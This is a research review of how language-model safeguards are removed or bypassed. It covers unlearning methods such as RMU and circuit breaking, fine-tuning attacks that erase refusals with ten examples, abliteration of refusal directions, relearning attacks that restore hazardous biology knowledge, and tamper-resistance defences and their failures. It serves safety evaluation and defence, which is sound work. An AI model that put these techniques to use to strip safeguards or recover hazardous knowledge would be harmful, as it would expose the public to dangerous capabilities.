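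RMU looks like forgetting on ordinary exams. The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B scores 29.9% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 64.4% for the original, while its score on a broad academic exam falls by only one point. But Li and colleagues found that the RMU model also did much worse on introductory virology and computer security, so the noise spreads beyond the material RMU targets.

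Li and colleagues also tried to read the answers directly from the activations with linear probes, which are simple classifiers. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide information, and in an early summary they described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

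### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU from hazardous topics to harmful answers in general. They reasoned that an attacker can word a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through much the same internal states to produce a harmful answer, whatever the wording. If training makes those states unusable, the wording should matter less.

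They therefore trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, so that the model's existing refusal would not get in the way. The main version of the method compares each new activation *h* on this text with the original activation *h*₀, and its loss is

*L*_break = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)), where cos(*h*, *h*₀) = (*h* · *h*₀) / (‖*h*‖ × ‖*h*₀‖).

At the start of training, *h* and *h*₀ are the same, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. Training rotates *h* until it is orthogonal to *h*₀ and the loss reaches zero. Because the loss is the maximum of the cosine and zero, turning *h* further doesn't lower it. A retain loss keeps activations on ordinary conversations close to the originals, as in RMU, and for Llama-3 the retain set also includes refusals. The weight of the retain loss starts at zero and equals that of the breaking loss by the end of training.

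RMU pushes the model's activations on every hazardous text towards the same large vector, whose size *c* needs careful tuning. Circuit breaking accepts any activation orthogonal to the original, so it needs no target vector. In Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average success rate across a range of attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on a conversation test.

That is a large improvement in blocking harmful answers, but the loss again has no term for what the model knows. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later obtained harmful output from circuit-broken models on every test request by altering the input's internal representation, so the models still had the capability.

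### Underneath the noise

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the internals of Zephyr-7B with those of its RMU version. On hazardous prompts, the RMU version's activations at the layer RMU targets were much larger than the original's and sharply different from them, which they described as the model flooding itself with "junk". When they cleared the junk by removing a single direction for each topic, the model wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of its lost score on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

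The post treats the rest of the loss as deeper unlearning. It suggests that RMU makes neurons that used to contribute biological knowledge write noise instead, so their old contribution is lost even after the noise is gone. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

For biology, that remainder may not have been deep either. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied the same RMU model but removed a separate noise direction at each layer. This brought the biology score to 64.7%, slightly above the original 64.4%, while removing one direction throughout brought it to 54.2%. Neither method changed the weights. The model must have had the knowledge all along, because removing the same set of directions for every question could hardly supply the answers to 1,273 different ones.

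Łucki and colleagues ran the same test on two other versions of the model. One had unlearned the material through negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, and it recovered to 45.1%. The other had only been trained to refuse questions on these topics, and it recovered to 50.7%. By this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training.

The protection also depended on a small share of the weights. Łucki and colleagues raised the biology score by at least ten points in each case by deleting 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for refusal training. Deleting weights can't add knowledge of biology, so these weights must have been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

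### Unlearning as a second switch

If RMU works by detecting a topic and injecting noise, it should sometimes disrupt answers to harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single term from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can do this. The paper compares such terms to backdoor triggers, which are words or phrases that set off a hidden behaviour in a model. If RMU had only removed facts, a related term should not have this effect.

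Dang and colleagues replaced the random vector used in unlearning with directions that represent concepts, and the unlearned models took on the matching behaviour. Models unlearned with a truthfulness direction scored higher on a test of truthful answers. Llama-3-8B's WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8% with a refusal direction, about as far as with a random vector, but unlearning also made it refuse every harmless request in the test.

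Dang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the model to remove the refusal component from its activations on hazardous text. Llama-3-8B's WMDP score fell to 38.4%, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. The resulting model is close to the willing but ignorant model described earlier. They acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge rather than remove it.

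Unlearning can work like refusal without relying on the same direction inside the model. An undated post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, examined six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. Only one, a variant of RMU, had a clean enough refusal direction for a fair test. Removing that direction cut the model's refusals from 98% to zero but did not restore the removed biology knowledge, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing the direction associated with unlearning recovered 61% of the lost score. This is only one model, but it suggests that a developer who combines refusal training with unlearning can get two separate barriers.

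The combination can also weaken refusal. Another of the six models, trained to say that it didn't know the answer to hazardous questions, refused none of the harmful requests in the test, whereas the original Llama refused 98% of them.

In a comment under Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of the researchers behind WMDP wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. For the versions tested here, refusal is the better description. Like refusal, RMU responds to a topic by blocking the use of knowledge that is still in the model, and the block takes up a small part of the network. RMU may be harder to bypass with a cleverly worded prompt, but in either case an attacker who can change the model's internals has one compact mechanism to remove. The evidence for other unlearning methods is more mixed. Łucki and colleagues recovered less knowledge from models trained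 with NPO, which could mean that NPO removed more of it or hid it in a way that was harder to reverse.

### Reading a secret that the model no longer repeats

Researchers can also use probes to look for memorised text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) collected passages that models could recite, such as the opening of a common software licence, and wrote paraphrases that the models could not recite. They trained a probe to tell the passages from the paraphrases, then tested it on a passage left out of its training. To succeed, the probe had to pick up a general sign of memorisation rather than particular words.

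Two texts can also differ in ways unrelated to memory, so Rupa and Andy measured how accurately the same procedure separates one paraphrase from another and subtracted that accuracy. The remaining advantage, averaged over the layers, was between 0.19 and 0.35 in three pretrained models.

Their cleanest test of unlearning used a small four-layer model trained to recite a secret sentence. Four of the five unlearning methods stopped the recitation, but after all five the probe could still detect the secret with 100% accuracy. In a version with nine secrets, editing the weights that held the association lowered the chance of recitation from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still scored 100%. They also trained the model to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets. It matched that model's behaviour almost exactly, but the probe scored 92% on it and only 66% on the model it was imitating,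 so some trace of the secrets remained.

The results on pretrained models are weaker. RMU hardly reduced recitation in Pythia-70M, a very small model, so there was little apparent forgetting to test with the probe. On one of the paper's measures, about one in twenty random shufflings of the labels would score 92.9% or more, so high accuracy on that model is weaker evidence than it looks. A network with random weights also showed an average advantage of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained one, although the random network's advantage was gone by the last layer.

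It is also unclear how useful the leftover signal would be to an attacker. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe was reading, the signal mostly disappeared at that layer, but the model still recited the passages almost as well as before. The probe seems to detect that a passage is familiar, which is separate from whatever produces its words, so a model could keep the signal after losing the text.

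### What probes miss

A probe can show that some information remains, but not that all of it is gone. With RMU, for example, Li and colleagues found almost nothing with probes. Łucki and colleagues used a different technique, turning each layer's activations directly into an answer, and got at most 31.8% on the biology questions. Yet the full 64.4% was recoverable from the same weights. The noise had hidden the answers from anyone reading the activations, and the model could use its knowledge again once the noise was gone.

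Probes can also fail because a developer has trained the model against them. Rupa and Andy built an unlearning method that targets the direction a probe reads at the last token of a passage. On one test, a new probe then misclassified every unseen passage. Swapping the two labels would make that probe a perfect classifier, so its 0% accuracy is not evidence of complete erasure. A probe that averaged over all the tokens, which the method had not targeted, still scored between 91% and 96% in the middle layers.

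Exam scores can also make recovery look more complete than it is. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an NPO model regained 64% of its lost biology score after an internal change, yet it wrote incoherent text whatever the question. For two RMU-type models, the post compared written explanations with the multiple-choice answers that had changed after the intervention. Only 40% to 47% of the sampled explanations supported the correct answer. The samples were small, and the unlearned models also reasoned badly about questions they had answered correctly throughout, so part of the problem was general damage. Still, a model that chooses the right answer but contradicts it in its explanation would not be much help to an attacker.

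## Fine-tuning experiments on refusal

Studies of model internals suggest that refusal takes up little of a network. If so, a small amount of further training should reverse it. Researchers have been testing this since 2023, first on ordinary safety-trained models and later on models with defences meant to withstand such training. Most of these defences did well in the papers that introduced them but much worse when other researchers attacked them.

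### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, worked with two leading models of the time: Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Then they tried 330 other harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5. (The starting figures vary because the instructions placed before the conversation varied.)

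| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

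Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, the same attack took five training steps. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe. Adding more harmful examples soon stopped making the attack more effective. Llama-2 reached 80.3% with 50 examples and went no higher with 100.

The third row showed a weakness in OpenAI's screening of its customers' training data. The ten examples taught the model only to put obedience first, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them.

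People fine-tune a model on data like Alpaca and Dolly to make it more useful, without intending to make it less safe. This did less damage, but it did some in every case that Qi and colleagues tried. They suggest that the new training may partly overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

Mixing 100 examples of refusal into the 100 harmful fine-tuning examples reduced GPT-3.5's share of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can require this mixture, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from leaving the refusals out.

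### Why so few examples are enough

Ten examples can't contain the answers to 330 other requests in 11 categories. The model must have had the answers already, and the training must have changed whether it gave them. The counting argument predicts this if refusal is one rule that covers many requests.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. They fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on 300 harmful examples at a time from three datasets. Two were about hacking and malicious code, and the third consisted of general harmful requests. All three weakened the model's refusals of malicious code, but the general dataset weakened them most. After training on it, the model complied with 92% to 98% of requests on three tests of harmful coding. If the model had a separate refusal mechanism for each subject, examples about other subjects shouldn't have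 weakened its refusals of malicious code.

They also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In three coding models that now complied with at least 97% of harmful requests, simple classifiers applied to the later layers ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. As in similar earlier results, the classifiers may be detecting little more than the topic. But the harmful training removed nearly all of the refusals and left whatever the classifiers detect in place.

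They picked out 100 requests for which a model fine-tuned on harmful code still gave an opening refusal a probability above 60%. For 74 of them, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. This complicates the idea that safety depends on the first few words of an answer. Harmful fine-tuning can change more than the opening, so a defence that protects only the opening isn't enough.

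### TamperBench

The defences that followed are hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks and measures. Casper and colleagues observe that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps, and that methods that resist it for longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that even the best defences last only several hundred.

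*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, applies the same tests to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways. Six use harmful fine-tuning, two use fine-tuning on harmless data, and one alters the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran an automated search of 40 trials to find the most damaging settings, or 7,560 trials in all. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most 10% of its MMLU-Pro score.

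The search matters because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as a badly chosen learning rate. The defence then looks stronger than it would be against a real attacker, who would try again.

Harmfulness here is the StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 1. **For each of the 21 models, the worst attack produced an average score above 0.74.** Since no answer can score above 1, each model must have complied with at least 74% of the test requests, according to the judge's scores.

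Most models did worse than that. Among the undefended ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average over all malicious attacks was between 0.82 and 0.85. The average attack did almost as much damage as the worst one, so an attacker doesn't have to choose the method carefully. Averaged over the models, the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning scored between 0.76 and 0.84. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage, with an average of 0.35 for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

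Limiting how much ability a model can lose changes the results for some models. Without that limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most "harmful" had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so its answers to harmful requests were probably not very useful.

Safety training by the developer made no consistent difference to what an attacker could achieve. After tampering, fully trained Qwen3 models scored slightly lower than their pretrained-only versions, while fully trained Llama 3 models scored slightly higher. Both versions of the Llama models refused about equally often, but the fully trained ones scored higher because they wrote better answers, so the danger depends on how capable the model is once its refusals are gone.

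Bigger models appeared no safer in a smaller set of tests. With 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The added defences achieved very little. A variant of circuit breaking had a worst score of 0.87, where the undefended model had 0.88. TAR, which trains against simulated tampering, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cost the model around half of its general ability. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. On two of the three, four of the defences changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others wrecked the Llama models, which fell from around 40% to below 10% on MMLU-Pro, yet attackers could still get harmfulness scores of 0.70 or more out of them. (These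 runs used the default settings from the original papers. In one of the two cases, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did similar damage, so the defence itself may not be to blame.)

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. One of them, Booster, cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after its settings were tuned, but it made almost no difference against a full-strength attack. A defence like this could protect a customer whose training data contains a few harmful examples, but it could not stop somebody who is trying to remove the refusals.

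The exact scores depend on the judge. The main judge gave the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average score of 0.85, while a second judge, a small model trained to imitate the first, gave it 0.76. But the gap between tampered and untampered models is so large that the overall result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

### Refusing later in the answer

One way to make refusal less shallow, as described earlier, is to train the model to turn back partway through a harmful answer. The developer takes a harmful request *x*, adds part of a harmful answer *h*, and trains the model to continue with a refusal *r*. The loss is

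*L* = −Σ log *P*(*r*ₜ | *x*, *h*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the refusal. It is small only if the model is likely to turn back even after it has started to comply. With *h* left empty, this is ordinary refusal training.

Training of this kind made models harder to jailbreak. A related method lengthens the refusal instead. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a version that spreads refusal over many token positions to make it harder to locate and remove.

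Tian and colleagues' defence, SafeHold, applies the idea during the customer's fine-tuning by adding two terms to the loss. One keeps the probabilities for the first token close to those of the original safe model, and the other rewards the model for completing the whole refusal. Together they cut the attack success rate by 72 percentage points on average, while the model wrongly refused only 2.7% of harmless requests. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test, which is good evidence that the later tokens matter.

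But SafeHold works only if the company controls the training. An attacker with a copy of the weights would leave out both terms. Even a model that learned before release to refuse late in an answer has learned only when to stop, and the attacker can train it on complete answers that contain no refusal.

### Rehearsing the attack

Other defences simulate tampering during safety training, in the hope that the model will still refuse after real tampering. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations while teaching it to refuse, because harmful fine-tuning makes those activations drift. Booster simulates a single step of harmful training and searches for weights that such a step hardly affects. A real attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so these simulations may be too mild.

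*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that rehearses a longer attack. It works in a loop:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for several hundred steps.
2. Record the attack vector δ, the difference between the copy's weights and the original's.
3. Train the original on safe responses, both as it is and with δ added to its weights.
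4. After up to 1,000 updates, discard δ and start again.

With θ for the weights, the loss in the third stage is

*L* = α × *L*_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × *L*_safe(θ).

*L*_safe measures how badly the model predicts safe responses, and α is one half in the main experiments. The first term trains the model to refuse even after an attack has changed its weights by δ, and the second trains it to refuse before any attack. Running a new attack for every update would be too slow, so PATCHER reuses each δ many times. Training with PATCHER takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long if the two stages run on separate processors.

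The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. After a fine-tuning attack with examples similar to those in the rehearsal, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56.0% of requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. With PATCHER, the compliance rate was 18.2%. It was 57.4% with Booster and 72.6% with Vaccine, so neither did better than ordinary safety training.

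That improvement was smaller when the attacker used examples from another collection, where PATCHER lowered the rate only from 76.1% to 71.4%. The defense also weakens as the attacker's dataset grows. The mathematical argument for the method shows that rehearsing more steps, up to the number the attacker takes, tightens a bound on the error in the defender's training signal, but it assumes that the attacker uses the same data and step size as the rehearsal. The attacker can choose both after studying the published model.

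### Models that break under harmful training

SEAM accepts that attackers will train the model and tries to make the result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, start from the gradients of two losses, the directions in weight space in which each loss rises fastest. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient for harmful answers and *g*_b the gradient for ordinary useful ones. SEAM minimises

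*L* = *L*_unlearn + α × *L*_refuse + β × cos(*g*ₐ, *g*_b).

The cosine term pushes the two gradients to point in opposite directions. An attacker's training step of size η moves the weights by −η*g*ₐ, which changes the loss on useful answers by about −η(*g*ₐ · *g*_b). When the gradients are opposed, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at useful answers as it gets better at harmful ones. *L*_unlearn moves the model away from harmful answers before the attack, so the attacker needs more steps, each of which further damages the model's useful answers. *L*_refuse trains the model to decline harmful requests. In tests without *L*_refuse, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of random guessing before any attack.

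SEAM worked as intended in the original experiments. With SEAM, Llama-2-7B kept nearly all of its ability, averaging 50.8% on four general tests compared with 51.6% without it, and customers could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. One experiment used seven categories of harm to build the defence and examples from the other seven to attack it. After the strongest attack, the undefended model scored 77.5% for harmfulness, while the SEAM model scored 0% and its general ability fell to 26.6%, close to guessing.

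However, the mildest attack in that experiment narrowly succeeded by Wang and colleagues' own standard, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. The SEAM model scored 11.7% on harmfulness and 49.7% on general ability. They also leave to later work the case where an attacker trains the model for a harmful task while deliberately protecting its other abilities.

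SEAM did much worse in a later test by other researchers. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each protected by one of five defences. After the attack, the undefended model complied with 76.6% of harmful requests and the SEAM version with about 73%. The version with TAR, the best of the five defences, complied with about half. The test wasn't an exact replication, because they had trained SEAM on different data and used a newer model. Still, the SEAM model almost certainly didn't collapse, since it gave harmful answers to nearly three quarters of the requests.

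A likely reason is that SEAM sets the two gradients against each other only at the published weights, and they may not stay opposed once training moves the weights.

### Compliance without any training

All of these defences try to make harmful training difficult, which helps only if the attacker needs to train. Kuo and colleagues did no training, yet raised the attack success rate against models defended with SEAM or TAR from below 10% in nearly every test to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three other open-weight models, likewise found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning still fail easily against methods that need fewer resources.

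This implies that a refusal defence leaves the knowledge in the model, where anyone who finds another way past the refusal can reach it. Blocking one way past the refusal doesn't make the others harder. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require defences that eliminate harmful knowledge. That follows only if the knowledge can be eliminated, and the unlearning methods examined so far have mostly failed to eliminate it.

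Several defences from 2026 also try to block the attack that needs no training, by protecting the refusal direction that an attacker would otherwise cut out of the weights. Cutting out that direction is commonly called abliteration, and Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) to counter it. ART simulates the cut during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the resulting model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning attacks worked as well as before. With ART and TAR combined, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. In a smaller model, ART also raised the share of harmless requests refused from zero to 11%.

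*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) plants a false signal in the model's response to harmful prompts, so that an attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds and removes the decoy. The defence is designed for an attacker who knows about it but has no copy of the original model and doesn't fine-tune. According to Russinovich, an attacker who estimates the direction again can bring the success rate back up to 65%. *INSEP* (November 2026) aims to make the refusal direction inseparable.

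These methods may well discourage people who only run a ready-made tool. But someone whose tool fails can fine-tune the model instead. ART alone didn't slow fine-tuning, and the decoy method isn't claimed to stop it.

### Wrong answers after the refusal is gone

Fool's Gold, a method by Russinovich at Microsoft, trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers once an attacker has removed its refusal. Russinovich assumes that the attacker will succeed, so he does not try to protect refusal. The aim is a model that behaves as if the knowledge were absent, although it is still in the weights.

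The training simulates the removal of the refusal direction and rewards answers in which one critical element is false. A separate part of the loss preserves the unmodified model's refusals and ordinary answers. In a harmless experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a marker phrase only after an attack. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before an attack and 99.98% after one.

He tested the full method on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards that were not in the training data. A language model judged whether each answer contained a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. Seven of the eight models met the target he had set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers had such a flaw, compared with between 2% and 45% for the same models without the defence. For the eighth, Qwen3.5-9B,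 the figure was only 20%.

The deception also survived a form of reinforcement learning that rewards compliance. More than half of Qwen3-14B's answers were fatally flawed afterwards, compared with 7% or 8% in the undefended model. The reward was the same for a right answer and a convincing wrong one, so the attacker's training didn't push the model to correct its errors.

But an attacker can make the same request many times and combine the answers. With 64 answers per request, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests he tried on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. These figures are rough because he tried only 24 requests per model, but the second is high enough that he claims protection for Qwen3.5-27B only against single answers. The defence does not cover attackers who already have correct material to train on. It also does not cover attackers who can get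 the original model, so it can't protect models that a company has already released. Wrong instructions for handling dangerous materials could also cause an accident, and Russinovich says that safe use would need closer control over what the false answers contain.

Unlike the other refusal defences, Fool's Gold leaves refusal as easy to remove as before, but the attacker must then work out which answers are true, which takes expertise or a reliable outside source. In this respect it is closer to removing knowledge than to protecting refusal, except that the true answers are still in the model for anyone who can recognise them.

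### Stripped models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on a home computer. These are counts of repositories, so some may hold identical weights. The search relied largely on keywords and known producers, with a language model sorting the results, so it could have missed models whose names or descriptions don't mention the removal.

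At least 1,055 accounts had produced such models, and 61% of them had published only one. In late 2025, somebody released a tool that reduced the job to a single command. About 89 new originals had appeared each month before then, and the average rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Russinovich reports that stripped versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release.

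Taking a model down does little good once others have copied it. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but other accounts and sites carry many of the same models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub projects that use or recommend a stripped model. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

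## Relearning experiments on unlearned models

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals because the model still contains the answers. If unlearning had removed those answers, fine-tuning on a few examples should restore little beyond what the examples contain. In most experiments, it has restored nearly all the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Some newer methods resist relearning much better, at least in tests by the researchers who designed them.

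### What a recovery proves

In a relearning attack, the attacker trains the unlearned model on the removed facts, other facts from the same field, or text on unrelated subjects. If the model recovers facts the attacker trained it on, that proves little without a comparison with a model never trained on them. But recovering held-out facts that nobody could infer shows that they were still in the weights. Recovery after training on unrelated text is even clearer evidence of this, because that text can't supply the answers.

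A failed attack is stronger evidence of removal when it trains the model on the removed facts than when it uses unrelated text. A model that relearns those facts no faster than one that never saw them probably has nothing left to recover. If only training on unrelated text has failed, an attacker with better data may still recover the facts.

Chen and colleagues compared three sets of training data in their experiments on invented authors. Retained text describes authors the model should still know, and forgotten text describes the ones it should not. The scores show how much of the forgotten text a Llama model with 3 billion parameters could reproduce:

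| | Before the attack | After training on retained text | After training on forgotten text | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never saw the text** | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| **Gradient ascent** | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| **NPO** | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| **RMU** | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. Further training on retained text alone nearly tripled the resulting model's score. The retained text contained none of the missing passages, so they must still have been in the weights. RMU seemed fairly robust until the attacker had both the retained and the unwanted text. A developer who tested it only with retained text would have thought it much safer than it was.

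### Facts the attacker never had

Deeb and Roger ran the main test of whether unlearning erases facts. They divided each set of questions into five parts of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. They then trained the model on four of the parts (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Three of the sets covered knowledge from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from the academic exam MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The main model was Llama 3 8B.

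The experiments used three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training the model on wrong answers. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the facts to forget while lowering it on text to keep. The facts were unlearned as plain sentences, but the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not pass merely by becoming worse at one format. The main result includes only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they should have kept.

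Their measure is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts) / (original model's accuracy on the same facts),

with both models tested after the same training. **For all three methods, the recovery rate on pretrained knowledge was at least 88%.**

The recovery rate is a share of the original accuracy, not of the accuracy lost. If the original model scores 70% and guessing scores 25%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, so the attack would have regained 36.6 of the 45 points that perfect unlearning would remove, or 81%. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

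The attack still restored most of the historical dates after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%. Limiting RMU's strength to keep the model useful therefore does not explain why the method failed.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack could recover facts that a model hides individually. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. The first half was unchanged during unlearning, so it must still have contained the birthdays. To make the hiding selective, they also trained the model to remember other, similar birthdays. The model scored 35% on the birthdays it should have forgotten and 82% on the others. After the attack, its score on forgotten birthdays not used in the attack rose to 83%. They aren't sure that this result carries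 over to more natural kinds of hiding.

In the one exception, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%, which is not far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, including those on invented authors, may therefore make unlearning look better than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

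### Text on other subjects

Some unlearned models recover the removed knowledge after training on text that does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters. The model then reproduced the passage.

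Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that how much knowledge a model recovers depends on how close the training text is to the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some sets than on others. When they used the same number of steps for every set and recorded the best score during training, most of the difference in recovery disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much knowledge as training on text about Harry Potter.

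Some researchers think that the form of the sentences used to retrain an unlearned model affects how much knowledge returns more than their topic does. To test this, they made a model forget ten invented authors, retrained it on one of two sets of questions, and then asked it for the authors' full names. One set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. The second set restored far more names, even though the first set contained the missing names in questions such as where a given author was born. The second set can't have taught the model names it didn't contain, so it must have revived the model's readiness to answer questions of that form.

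Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the unwanted facts in many different ways before unlearning them, which reduced this kind of recovery in their tests.

Unrelated text doesn't always restore removed knowledge, however. Dang and colleagues could not restore WMDP knowledge this way, but a small number of hazardous or related samples restored all of it. Biology samples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Since papers on pathogens contain nothing about computer networks, this result suggests that the same mechanism was blocking knowledge of both subjects.

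### Sixteen steps

The attacks described so far show that knowledge remains, but a defender also needs to know how much work it takes to recover it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model for each method, added one model published by another team, and attacked all 65 in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or activations.

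The table shows the best version of each method. The first three columns give accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, and the last gives a score out of 10 for answering open-ended questions.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No unlearning** | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| **Gradient difference** | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| **RMU** | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
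| **RMU with adversarial training** | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| **RepNoise** | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| **ELM** | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| **Circuit breaking** | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| **TAR** | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| **PB&J** | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness before any tampering. Tampering raised its score by 40 points, but prompt attacks raised it by only two, so someone who tested it only through prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone.

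None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, equivalent to over 300 more correct answers on the full 1,273-question biology exam. The examples came from biology papers, and some attacks used the same collection of papers that the unlearning had targeted, so the examples may have included some of the removed material. But 64 passages are unlikely to contain 300 of the answers, and one small weight update could hardly teach them.

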